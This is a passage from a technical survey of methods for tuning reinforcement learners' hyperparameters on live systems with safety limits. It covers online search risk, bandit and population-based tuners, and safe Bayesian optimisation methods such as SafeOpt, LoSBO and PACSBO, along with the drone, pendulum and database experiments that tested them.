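The rollback limits lasting damage to the policy, but it comes only at the end of a trial. At one action a second, 200,000 steps take 2.3 days, and a dangerous policy could act for all of that time. The check can also miss a gradual decline, because each accepted trial becomes the new baseline. Ten trials that each lose 9% would leave performance at 39% of its original level without triggering a rollback. Comparing each trial with the best one so far would fix this, but it would also cause more rollbacks when the environment itself becomes harder.

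The optimiser also compares scores from different stages of learning, so a mediocre setting tried on a well-trained learner can score higher than a good setting tried on a beginner. Hakhverdyan acknowledges that standard Bayesian optimisation is not designed for a learner that changes in this way. Mohan and colleagues found that the best setting can itself shift during training. Individual runs also varied considerably with the random seed.

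### What the search adds to the risk

Hakhverdyan measured reward, not violations, but the number of trials is enough for a rough calculation. If each trial has an independent probability $p$ of causing a violation, the probability of at least one violation in $n$ trials is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table uses $p = 2\%$ and trials of 200,000 steps, with one action a second.

| Search | Trials | Time spent on trials | Chance of at least one violation |
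|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter online search | 5 | 12 days | 10% |
| Longer online search | 10 | 23 days | 18% |
| Grid of two values for SAC's five hyperparameters | 32 | 74 days | 48% |
| Grid of two values for PPO's seven hyperparameters | 128 | 296 days | 92% |

The 2% is only an illustration. Real trials would differ in risk and, without resets, would not be independent. The default setting also carries some risk. If it has a 0.5% chance of a violation in the same period, running it for ten periods gives a 5% chance, so the ten-trial search adds about 13 percentage points.

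To keep the total risk of ten trials below 1%, each trial must have a risk of about 0.1% or less. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 trials without a violation, far more than the ten planned. The operator therefore needs some other reason to trust an untried setting, such as an assumption that similar settings behave similarly. Bayesian optimisation with safety constraints is based on this assumption.

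A reward-only tuner also does not penalise settings that have caused a violation. If reckless driving earns more reward, the tuner will propose more settings that produce it. Repeated trials of a bad setting can then be more dangerous than the table shows.

### Tuning only at the start of a learner's life

One way to limit the number of trials is to tune only during a short initial period and then fix the settings. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) argue in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should evaluate long-running learners under this restriction. Someone who deploys a learner in a water treatment plant cannot run it for its whole lifetime with each candidate setting, yet researchers routinely do the equivalent in simulation. In the proposed test, they run each setting for $k$ percent of the lifetime, then evaluate the best one over a full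 lifetime.

On two simulated tasks of 10 million steps, DQN with $k = 1$ learned quickly for the first 100,000 steps and then its performance collapsed. In one task, the learner catches falling objects while the layout of its observations changes every 10,000 steps. The other is a version of CartPole that never ends. The CartPole result is especially relevant to safety because the score is the share of recent steps on which the pole stayed up, so a falling score means the learner is dropping the pole more often. The CartPole task never changed, so a changing environment cannot explain the collapse there.

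This seems to happen because short trials favour settings that learn fast. In the catching task, 1% tuning chose a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole lifetime chose 0.0001. In CartPole, 1% tuning chose an exploration rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. SAC showed a similar pattern on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk for the first half of its life and run for the second. After tuning on the first 1%, it initially walked better than with the default settings, but it learned almost nothing once the task changed to running.

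Longer tuning periods generally helped, but 20% was not enough in Jelly Bean World, a grid world where the values of some items kept switching. Mesbahi and colleagues had more success changing the learner. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the neural network, prevented much of the collapse in CartPole whichever rule they used to pick the settings. It did poorly in Jelly Bean World, where a penalty for moving far from the initial weights worked best.

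They propose this procedure for evaluating learners, not as a tuning method, and it takes much more experience in total than its name suggests. Their grid for the catching task has 960 combinations, so a full sweep at 1% of a lifetime each would take 9.6 lifetimes, or 96 with the ten random seeds they used per setting. If all the trials had to share 1% of one 10-million-step lifetime, ten settings would get only 10,000 steps each, and the bias toward fast learning would probably be even stronger.

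An early deadline for tuning helps on a live system because engineers can supervise a few days of tuning more closely than several years of it. But the results suggest that they should keep supervising the system closely after tuning ends, because a setting can pass its trial and fail much later.

### Switching settings within one run

Trials can be shorter than 200,000 steps. A bandit algorithm can choose a new setting at every policy update. It chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, weighing the option that looks best against those it has tried less often.

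Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ULTHO*, apply this idea in two stages. Before each update, their algorithm first picks which hyperparameter to adjust, such as the learning rate or batch size, and then picks one of three values for it. In both stages it takes the option $\psi$ with the highest score:

$$Q(\psi) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\psi)}}$$

Here $Q(\psi)$ is the average estimated return after recent updates that used the option, $N(\psi)$ is the number of times the algorithm has used it, $t$ counts the updates, and $c$ controls how much the algorithm explores. The average covers only the last $W$ results, so older results are dropped as the learner changes.

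Suppose $c = 1$ and $t = 100$. A value used 50 times with an average of 0.6 scores $0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90$. A value used only 5 times with an average of 0.2 scores $0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16$, so the algorithm tries it again despite its lower average. This is a sensible way to check whether early results were unlucky, but if the second value is dangerous, the algorithm will still keep returning to it, because $\log t$ grows without limit.

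ULTHO's average normalised test score on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, was 56.0, against 40.4 for PPO with fixed settings. Three methods that trained four learners at once scored between 33.6 and 51.2. ULTHO used 25 million steps per game and the others 100 million. ULTHO did not beat PPO on MiniGrid, a set of small navigation tasks with rare rewards.

Those 25 million steps don't include the steps needed to choose $c$ and $W$. Yuan and colleagues tested six combinations of the two on Procgen, for a total of 150 million steps per game, more than the rival methods used. The results varied little between combinations, so an operator could probably skip this search. Still, a tuner with its own hyperparameters can require extra tuning that the reported step count leaves out.

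ULTHO also scores each option with the learner's value estimate, not with the rewards that follow. One of the hyperparameters it adjusts is the weight on training the value network, so a setting that makes the estimates too optimistic could score highest for that reason alone. On a live system, it would be better to choose settings using independent measurements of reward and cost.

*HyperController* (Gornet, Kantaros and Sinopoli, 2025) instead predicts how each hyperparameter value will change the reward. The method is based on the Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating the state of a changing system from noisy measurements. It divides each hyperparameter's range into a fixed number of values (about ten is recommended) and learns a separate predictor for each value. In the version that worked best, a predictor multiplies the most recent change in reward by a learned coefficient,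 which depends on both the predictor's value and the value used before. For each hyperparameter separately, the tuner then picks the value with the highest predicted change.

In tests on five simulated control tasks, with ten seeds per method, each method tuned PPO's learning rate, batch size, clipping range and one other setting. HyperController had the highest median reward on four of the five tasks. Its search took less than 0.1 minutes of computing time over 1,000 training iterations, while two methods based on Bayesian optimisation took more than 10 minutes. This saves researchers a lot of computing time but does little for safety, because the learner acts on the system just as often.

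The prediction rule could also cause trouble by making the tuner experiment just after performance drops. Every coefficient starts at zero, so the predicted change for an untried value is always zero. If reward has just fallen by 10 and the familiar values have coefficients around 0.5, their predicted change is about −5, which makes any untried value look better. Gornet and colleagues leave the tuner's use during deployment to future work.

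Both bandit methods score a setting almost immediately, but its harm may appear only after the tuner has switched to another, as with the entropy weight that widened the example controller's output. A practical safeguard is to give these methods a short list of mild values. ULTHO's learning rates on Procgen, for instance, were 0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.001, a fourfold range compared with Hakhverdyan's 100,000-fold range.

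### Training a population

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and copies the successful ones. It adjusts the settings during training, so it produces a schedule of values instead of a single fixed setting. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, describe the standard procedure, which they ran with 32 PPO learners in a simulator:

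1. Start all the learners with different hyperparameters and train each for a fixed interval, in this case 1 million steps.
2. Evaluate each learner and rank them by average reward.
3. Replace the bottom quarter with copies of learners from the top quarter, including both weights and hyperparameters.
4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.25, chosen at random, and train everyone for another interval.

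Ranking learners by score can favor short-term gains over long-term ones. A lower learning rate or less exploration often improves the score at once, because the learner stops straying from what already works. Learners with low values therefore rank higher and are copied, until the whole population is refining a mediocre solution. Repeated copying also makes the learners more alike. On Walker2D, population-based training scored 3,822 after 50 million steps per learner, while random search scored 3,309. After a billion steps, the score for population-based training had barely changed, while random search, which never copies anything, had reached 7,005.

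Doulazmi and colleagues' variant splits the 32 learners into four groups and ranks the learners within each group at a different interval: every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. When a learner in a slower group outperforms one in a faster group, the algorithm can copy the better learner's weights and hyperparameters to the other. It copies only weights from faster groups to slower ones, so that short-sighted settings do not spread. The table shows the results after a billion steps, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

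| Task | Random search | Population-based training | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2026), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, address the same problem with only eight learners. Their method starts with short intervals between changes of settings, restarts when progress stalls, and doubles the interval each time. It did better across eight tasks than five earlier population methods with untuned intervals. The best interval for the older methods varied a lot between tasks, from 1% or 3.3% of training on Hopper to 10% or 33.3% on Humanoid.

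None of these methods suits a system that exists only once, which is why Hakhverdyan rules them out for online tuning. Eight learners could take turns on one machine, but the search would take eight times as long, and each learner would start with the machine in the state the previous one had left it, including any wear. The 32 learners above took 32 billion steps in total, which would take one robot about 20 years at 50 actions a second.

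### The losing learners

Some operators do have many copies of their system. A warehouse may run hundreds of identical robots, and a website can assign different policies to different groups of users. The main obstacle for them is safety, because the method finds good settings by also running worse ones. In a warehouse fleet, the worst quarter of the learners would be controlling real robots.

If eight learners each have a 2% chance of a violation in each interval, the chance of at least one violation is 15% in the first interval and 80% over ten intervals. Replacing a poorly performing robot's weights with those of a better learner stops the bad policy, but does not undo any damage to the robot or to anything it has hit.

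Longer intervals correct the short-sightedness by giving slow but promising settings a fair chance, but they also leave dangerous settings in control for longer. At 50 actions a second, an interval of 1 million steps lasts 5.6 hours, and one of 50 million lasts 11.6 days. The restarts used by Chebykin and colleagues are also unsuitable for real robots. Each restart shrinks and perturbs the weights of half the learners and replaces the other half's weights with random ones. This helps the population escape a dead end in a simulator, but it would put half of a real fleet under untrained policies.

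An operator could include violations in the ranking, so that a learner with many of them would lose. This would stop unsafe settings from spreading, but only after they had caused violations.

### A population of language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained groups of eight models on puzzles, on a mix of reasoning problems, and on simulated personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and other applications. They compared each group with eight models trained separately on the same computing budget.

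The rules are more cautious than the standard ones because test scores for language models are noisy. The tuner changes a model only if that model is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than a set margin. It then gives the model new hyperparameters and, if the gap is large enough, also copies in a stronger model's weights and mixes hyperparameter values from both models. The tuner can change the learning rate, the clipping range, the number of attempts per problem, and even the learning algorithm.

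One experiment on the puzzles began with deliberately aggressive settings, including a high learning rate and wide clipping. The separately trained models improved at first, then deteriorated and never recovered.

| Method | Average accuracy from well-tuned settings | Average accuracy from aggressive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Population that copies weights but never changes settings | 77.7% | 70.1% |
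| Full population method | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Copying models between learners alone accounts for about 82% of the improvement from aggressive settings. Much of the apparent benefit of tuning therefore comes from replacing failed models with luckier ones, which a learner on a single live system can't do because it has no other learners to copy from.

The score used to select models measured accuracy on the puzzles and reasoning problems, and the share of assistant tasks completed. It did not measure safety separately, so a model that completed more tasks by taking reckless shortcuts would have been selected unless a check for task success happened to catch the shortcut. Adding a safety measure to the score would help, but the test sets were small. One had 55 tasks, and a harmful behaviour that occurs in 1% of tasks has a 58% chance of not appearing in 55 attempts.

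### Moving the result out of the simulator

Where a decent simulator exists, a good plan is to keep the population there and move the winning settings to the real system. The losing learners then do no harm, and the operator avoids almost all of the exposure calculated above. However, the winning settings are only part of what made the population successful.

Xu and colleagues tested whether their population's final settings would transfer to new models on the same set of reasoning problems. They took the median or most common final value of each hyperparameter and trained eight new models from scratch with those values fixed. The new models did better than those trained with the original settings, but not as well as the population. Some of the benefit therefore carried over without a schedule. The rest presumably came from changing the settings during training and from copying successful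 models.

An operator could instead replay the whole schedule, giving the real learner the sequence of values that the winner used. In the puzzle experiment, the learning rate rose early and then fell, and the number of attempts per problem tended to grow, so a fixed setting discards information. But the winner's history usually combines the histories of several learners, since its weights came from whichever learner was ahead at each ranking. A learner that replays the schedule gets the changes in settings without the jumps to better weights. Doulazmi and colleagues found that these jumps can matter a good deal, since their four-group method still improved performance significantly when they fixed all the hyperparameters and only copied weights.

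A schedule from simulation can also be mistimed if the real controller learns faster. Suppose that, in simulation, the example controller's mean output reaches 0.8 after 500,000 steps, and the schedule has cut its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.05 by then. The limit of 1.0 is four standard deviations away, so about 0.003% of actions exceed it. If the real controller reaches 0.8 after only 300,000 steps, its standard deviation is still 0.1, and 2.3% of its actions exceed the limit, about 700 times the simulated rate. An engineer could tie the standard deviation to the mean instead of the step count, but the simulated population would then have to train under that rule too.

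The operator may prefer to skip the replay and transfer the trained policy, along with the last settings in the schedule. The real system then avoids the early phase of learning, when the policy performs poorly. But schedules often end with a low learning rate, which suits refining a policy that already works in the simulator. If the real system differs or later changes, the learner may correct itself too slowly, much like Tomashevskiy's simulated car after a switch in traffic. Restarting the schedule would restore a higher learning rate, but it would also bring back the exploration that the operator used a simulator to avoid.

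## Searching only among settings believed safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation assumes that similar settings produce similar results. The tuner starts with a setting that engineers know to be safe, measures how far the system stays from its safety limit, and tries a new setting only if the measurements so far imply that it is safe too. Unlike Hakhverdyan's reward-only search, it skips promising settings that might be dangerous.

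The method has tuned controllers on real drones and industrial machines with few or no violations. Those controllers were not learners, and a learner's settings are harder to tune this way.

### How far one safe result reaches

Suppose a tuner runs a setting of 1.0 and measures a safety margin of 0.5, where a margin below zero means a violation. The measurement is accurate to within 0.1, so the true margin is at least 0.4. If the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting, then at a distance $d$ from 1.0 it is at least

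$$0.4 - 2d$$

This stays at or above zero up to $d = 0.2$, so the tuner can safely try anything from 0.8 to 1.2.

Each new result can extend the range. Suppose the margin actually falls by 1 per unit as the setting rises, and the measurements happen to be exact. At 1.2 the tuner measures 0.3, which lets it go another 0.1, to 1.3. There it measures 0.2 and can go to 1.35. The steps keep shrinking, and the search never gets past 1.4, because beyond that the margin is smaller than the possible measurement error. Settings up to 1.5 are safe, but the tuner can't reach them all. It also can't cross an unsafe stretch to reach safe settings on the other side.

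The method's safety depends on the assumed rate of 2. If the true rate is 4, the margin at the edge of the first range could be $0.4 - 4 \times 0.2 = -0.4$. The tuner could then cause a violation on its second trial even if it follows its rule exactly.

### Gaussian processes

Most safe tuners replace this simple calculation with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every setting, including untested ones. The model treats the unknown margins at different settings as correlated Gaussian variables. A function called the kernel determines the correlation, which is close to 1 for neighbouring settings and fades with distance. The engineer chooses the kernel's length scale, which controls how quickly the correlation fades.

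After $n$ tests with measured margins $y$, the predicted margin $\mu$ and its variance $\sigma^2$ at a setting $a$ are

$$\mu(a) = k(a)^\top (K + R^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma^2(a) = \kappa^2 - k(a)^\top (K + R^2 I)^{-1} k(a)$$

Here $k(a)$ lists the covariances between the new setting and each tested one, $K$ holds the covariances among the tested settings, $R$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and $\kappa$ is the prediction's standard deviation before any tests. The prediction is a weighted sum of past measurements. Its variance starts at $\kappa^2$ and falls with each test of a nearby setting.

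With a single noise-free measurement, the formulas reduce to $\mu = \rho y$ and $\sigma = \kappa\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the new setting and the tested one. The table uses a measured margin of $y = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. The tuner accepts a setting if the lower confidence bound, two standard deviations below the prediction, is at least zero.

| Correlation with the tested setting | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Accepted? |
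|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.156 | 0.163 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.218 | 0.014 | Barely |
| 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.300 | −0.200 | No |

The last setting has a predicted margin of 0.4 and may well be safe, but the prediction is still too uncertain to rely on. Testing a setting closer to it would reduce the uncertainty.

### SafeOpt

The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, from 2015, which originally treated a setting as safe if its performance stayed above a minimum. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to safety constraints that are separate from performance. Their version models performance and each safety margin with Gaussian processes and repeats four steps:

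1. Compute the safe set, which contains every setting whose lower confidence bound is at or above zero for all the margins.
2. Within the safe set, find the settings that could be the best. These are the ones whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound.
3. Also within the safe set, find the settings that could enlarge it. A setting qualifies if a measurement at its upper bound would show that some new setting is safe.
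4. From these two groups, test the setting with the widest confidence interval, then update the models.

Early tests tend to lie near the edge of the safe set, where uncertainty is greatest. Once the set becomes harder to expand, the algorithm alternates between trying to expand it and comparing the best candidates. It saves trials by skipping settings that could neither be the best nor expand the set, however uncertain their results are.

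The theorem behind the algorithm makes two promises, which hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every setting tested during the whole search is safe, and after a finite number of tests the algorithm finds a setting that performs within a chosen tolerance of the best one it could safely reach. The safety promise requires several assumptions:

- Engineers know at least one safe setting to start from.
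- Performance and margins are fixed functions of the setting, and large measurement errors are rare.
- The functions suit the chosen kernel, and the user knows an upper bound $B$ on their norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

The original proof that the search finds the best reachable setting also uses a known limit on slope, like the rate of 2 in the example. In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped this limit and relied on the Gaussian process alone. This keeps the safety guarantee, but the proof of full exploration no longer applies.

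The bound $B$ directly affects which settings the tuner tries. The confidence interval must extend $b_n$ standard deviations on either side of the prediction, where

$$b_n = B + 4R\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

and $\gamma_n$ measures the most that the tests so far could have revealed about the functions. If $B$ is too low, the intervals are too narrow and the safe set can include dangerous settings.

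Berkenkamp and colleagues considered this formula potentially too conservative for experiments, so they used $b_n = 2$ for their linear controller. They note that a constant value roughly limits the chance of failure in each test, not over the whole search. A Gaussian variable falls more than two standard deviations below its mean 2.3% of the time. If 30 tests all had lower bounds of exactly zero and independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%. The chance should be lower in real searches, because many tests lie well inside the safe set.

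### Tuning a real quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. In the first experiment, the drone had to move 1 metre sideways in trials of 5 seconds, and the algorithm tuned two gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to errors in position and speed. Each gain could range from −0.6 to 0.1, which deliberately included positive values that would crash the drone. The search started from a stable but sluggish controller with both gains at −0.4, and a setting counted as safe if it did not perform much worse than that controller. After 30 tests, the algorithm had found a fast, smooth controller without testing any unsafe setting.

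The second experiment used a more complex controller and at first defined safety only by tracking error, the drone's distance from where it should be. Aggressive settings produced a small error, so the tuner classified them as safe, but they also amplified sensor noise. The researchers stopped the search after the first serious crash, then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. With this limit, the search stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous settings and still found a better controller.

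The crash could have happened even with a working Gaussian process, because SafeOpt protects only the quantities engineers have it measure, and tracking error was a poor measure of danger. A tuner that relies on a learner's reward to judge safety can fail in the same way.

In a third set of experiments, the drone flew a circle with a radius of 1 metre. The researchers treated the target speed as a context, a measurable condition that affects the results but that the tuner does not choose. The Gaussian process learned how margins varied with both gains and speed, so results at 1 metre per second helped identify safe settings at slightly higher speeds. The drone safely reached 1.8 metres per second this way. The best settings became less aggressive as speed rose, so those that worked best at low speed would have been unsafe at higher speeds.

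These are good results on real hardware, but each search tuned only two parameters. Berkenkamp and colleagues say the algorithm mostly suits problems with few parameters, because the computation and choosing a suitable kernel both become difficult as the number grows.

### A bound that users cannot know

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that the safety guarantee rarely applies in practice. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation had replaced the theoretical confidence intervals with a convenient constant, usually two, three or four standard deviations. They tested the consequences by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with a norm of 10, each time from a random safe setting and with random measurement noise.

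| Confidence intervals | Runs with a violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Theoretical formula, with the norm bound wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Theoretical formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The formula was supposed to keep the chance of a violation below 1% per run, but with the wrong norm bound it was 13%. The exact rates apply only to this function, and the safety threshold was close to the function's average, so there were probably many unsafe settings to avoid. Still, the experiment is convincing evidence that a wrong bound can cause violations even when everything else about the model is correct.

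A user could avoid the problem by choosing the right bound on the unknown function's norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge, such as how quickly a motor heats up or how far a valve can open. A very high guess may make the confidence intervals so wide that the tuner never leaves its starting point. The norm also has no familiar physical meaning, so the user can't easily tell which guesses are high.

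*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter paper for control engineers, concludes that algorithms of this type cannot ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on such a bound. This criticism of the guarantee doesn't prove that every application is dangerous. Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone stayed within its limits with a constant of two once the researchers had chosen the right constraints. But an operator who needs assurance before the first trial can't get it from the theorem without knowing $B$.

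### Three ways to replace the bound

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution is Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), which uses the simple calculation from the margin example. If a test at setting $x$ gives a measurement $y$, the algorithm adds another setting $x'$ to the safe set when

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error, $L$ is the largest possible slope, and $h$ is the safety threshold. With $y = 0.5$, $E = 0.1$, $L = 2$ and $h = 0$, this gives the distance of 0.2 calculated earlier.

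If $E$ and $L$ are correct and the starting settings are safe, LoSBO never tests an unsafe setting. The Gaussian process only helps choose what to test within the safe set, so a poor model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. However, LoSBO has not been proven to find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, although they saw no such failure in their experiments.

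A slope limit is easier to judge than a norm, and the 2025 paper suggests deriving it from physics or a highly accurate simulation. It is still an assumption about untried settings. Estimating the slope from tests on the live system doesn't solve the problem, because those tests must already be safe. The limit on measurement error can also be hard to justify for a learner, because its random actions make the results vary. The example controller's Gaussian output is unbounded, so the error in a margin based on its highest output is unbounded too.

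*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) instead estimates the norm bound from data as the search proceeds. A small neural network makes a first estimate. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and checks the estimate against the average of their norms, plus a statistical allowance. In an example where the true norm was 1, the smallest bound that passed this check was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The tuner can therefore start cautiously and explore more freely as data accumulates. *PACSBO* also estimates separate bounds for smaller regions, since a function may be smooth near the tested settings and erratic elsewhere.

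PACSBO replaces the known bound with an assumption that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. The researchers acknowledge that some functions violate this assumption, especially ones with a very large norm when measurements are few. A search always starts with few measurements, so the estimate is least reliable at the start, when it is most needed. In a hardware test, PACSBO tuned two control gains for a Furuta pendulum, a device that balances a rod on a rotating arm, and had no failures in 15 samples. The researchers left a proof of safety to future work.

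*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) provides such a proof for an improved method. The algorithm sorts 1,000 random functions by norm and chooses a bound near the top of the list, instead of using the average norm. The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. In tests on 200 artificial functions, the estimated bound was too low only twice.

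With the values used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the whole search is safe with a probability of at least $0.9 \times 0.99 = 89.1\%$. The permitted risk of up to 10.9% is too high for many live systems. A user can choose stricter values, but the search may then explore less. The assumption is also hard to check because an engineer has one real system, not a random sample of them. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that it amounts to a prior belief about the true function.

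Their experiments show an advantage over guessing the norm. They trained policies for six simulated tasks with SAC, then changed the simulations, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. The tuner kept each policy's weights fixed and adjusted only a constant correction to its actions, which consisted of one to eight numbers. It improved the reward on all six tasks without a violation. SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often caused violations, including crashes of the lunar lander, while a high guess mostly made it explore too little or stop early. The new method also improved the controller of a real Furuta pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe test. In all of these tests, reinforcement learning finished before the safe search began, so the search did not include learning rates.

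### Why a learning rate is harder than a controller gain

A search of the literature found no test in which safe Bayesian optimisation chose a learning rate or exploration setting for a reinforcement learner on a live system. Most tests tune controller gains, which have a roughly fixed effect. If a drone flies badly with one pair of gains, restoring the old pair usually restores the old behaviour, provided the drone is undamaged. The effect of a learning rate depends on what the learner has already learned and on the data it receives next, and restoring the old rate does not undo the updates made with the new one.

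This breaks the assumption that the margin is a fixed function of the setting. Suppose learning erodes the margin in the earlier example by 0.05 an hour, while the slope limit of 2 still holds. After $t$ hours, the safe distance around the tested setting is

$$\frac{0.4 - 0.05t}{2}$$

The safety margin falls from 0.2 to 0.1 after 4 hours and to zero after 8. From then on, the old measurement no longer shows that even the tested setting is safe. A trial as long as Hakhverdyan's, 2.3 days at one action a second, would last longer than the measurement stays valid. Shorter trials would give more recent measurements but could miss harm that takes longer to develop. How fast the margin shrinks may also depend on the learning rate under test, so the tuner can't measure it once and correct for it.

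A small change in learning rate can also make a stable system unstable. In the simplest case, where gradient descent fits a quadratic curve, each update multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. With $h = 1$, a learning rate of 1.9 multiplies the error by −0.9 at each update, shrinking it to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 updates. Raising the rate by about 10%, to 2.1, changes the multiplier to −1.1, and the error grows almost 14,000-fold over the same number of updates. Tokmak and colleagues (2025) give a similar example, a system that is stable when a parameter is 0.9999 but unstable when it is 1.0001.

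A valid slope limit would have to account for this edge, which could make the safe steps extremely small. A limit estimated only from stable rates could be far too low. The edge can also move during learning. If the curvature rises from 1 to 1.2, the highest stable rate falls from 2 to 1.67, and a rate of 1.9 that passed its trial becomes unstable. Mohan and colleagues found that the settings that give the best return can also shift during training, so a tuner may need to keep searching while its safety measurements become outdated.

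### Treating change as a context

If engineers can measure whatever changes the effect of a setting, such as the drone's speed, the Gaussian process can include it as a context. König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*, used this approach to tune a real machine while it was operating. The machine, a type common in semiconductor manufacturing, positions objects using nanometre-level measurements. Their tuner, based on another safe Bayesian optimisation algorithm called GoOSE, adjusted four control gains. The contexts were the distance of each movement and the weight of the load, and the safety constraint limited vibration.

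Their version of GoOSE considers only settings whose upper confidence bound on vibration is within the limit, and chooses the one that could have the lowest positioning error. It saves computing time by dropping the original algorithm's separate search for settings that could enlarge the safe set. If no setting appears safe in a new context, it uses a backup setting that engineers chose in advance, which must be safe in every context.

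In one experiment, the load alternated between 0.4 and 2 kilograms every 15 movements. After three load changes, the tuner found the best gains almost immediately because it already had data for both weights. In a longer experiment with 300 movements of random length, König and colleagues report no violations of the vibration limit. A simpler method interpolated between the best settings in a grid of 1,900 recorded combinations. It often exceeded the limit because it lacked a good estimate of the uncertainty between those measurements, and it once triggered an emergency stop on a 6-millimetre movement, a length between those in the grid.

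The tuner also needed information about what was changing. In a simulation with an artificial drift, König and colleagues compared a version that received the amount of drift as a context with one that did not. The version with the context kept adjusting the gains and stayed close to the best performance, while the other performed worse.

*Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar method to databases, where the contexts are the mix of queries and the stored data. Its tuner, OnlineTune, is designed to change a database's configuration while customers use it. Existing tuners work on a copy of the database. In the paper's tests of two of them, 50% to 70% of the recommended configurations performed worse than the default, and the tuning made the system hang twice by allocating more memory than the machine had. Even the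 best configurations from those searches performed worse than the default after 75 minutes of a changing workload.

OnlineTune updates the configuration every three minutes by default and requires performance to stay at or above that of the default configuration. It searches a small region around the best configuration so far and gradually moves or enlarges that region. It judges safety by combining the Gaussian process's lower bound with rules from database experts, although it can relax a rule that seems to exclude good configurations. It made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe recommendations than other methods. The remaining unsafe recommendations may be acceptable if they only slow a system for a few minutes, but not if they could break a robot.

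An engineer could give a tuner contexts that describe a learner's progress, such as its average action, its recent reward and the number of updates so far. Measuring a learner's progress is harder than measuring a load, because a neural network can have many thousands of weights, and two networks that look alike on a few summary measures may respond differently to the same learning rate. Loads and workloads also recur, so old data becomes useful again, but a learner may never return to an earlier stage. The tuner would then have to keep predicting margins for contexts it has not seen, where a Gaussian process is least certain.

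Exploration may be more manageable, at least when the setting directly controls the amount of randomness. Changing the example controller's standard deviation affects its next action, and changing it back removes the extra randomness at once, although any updates made in the meantime remain. The average output would be a natural context, but the engineer would still have to choose the safety measure carefully. A tuner that counted violations would get almost no warning before they rose sharply. With a mean of 0.6 and a limit of 1.0, expected violations per 1,000 actions rise from practically zero at a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.03 at 0.1 and 3.8 at 0.15.

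The distance between the highest output and the limit gives an earlier warning. In 1,000 actions, the highest output is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The average margin below the limit is therefore about 0.24 at a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.08 at 0.1 and −0.09 at 0.15. Because the margin falls steadily as the standard deviation rises, results from safe settings help predict what happens at unsafe ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues similarly used a limit on rotation speed to measure how close the drone came to dangerous behaviour, instead of waiting for crashes.

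### Limiting the policy's parameters

A tuner can check the policy that each update would produce instead of predicting the effect of a learning rate. *Learning safety in model-based reinforcement learning using MPC and Gaussian processes* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2023) tested this approach on a simulated drone. The policy was a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again. Q-learning adjusted three numbers in the controller: the strength of gravity in its model, the effect of vertical thrust, and how far to stay from the constraints.

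After each flight, the algorithm records these parameters, $\theta$, and the worst violation of each constraint. Gaussian processes learn to predict the violations from the parameters. The next update then finds the new parameters $\theta_+$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta_+ - \theta\rVert^2 + \alpha\, g^\top(\theta_+ - \theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient from Q-learning. Without constraints, the solution is the ordinary update, $\theta_+ = \theta - \alpha g$. The algorithm adds the requirement that, for every constraint,

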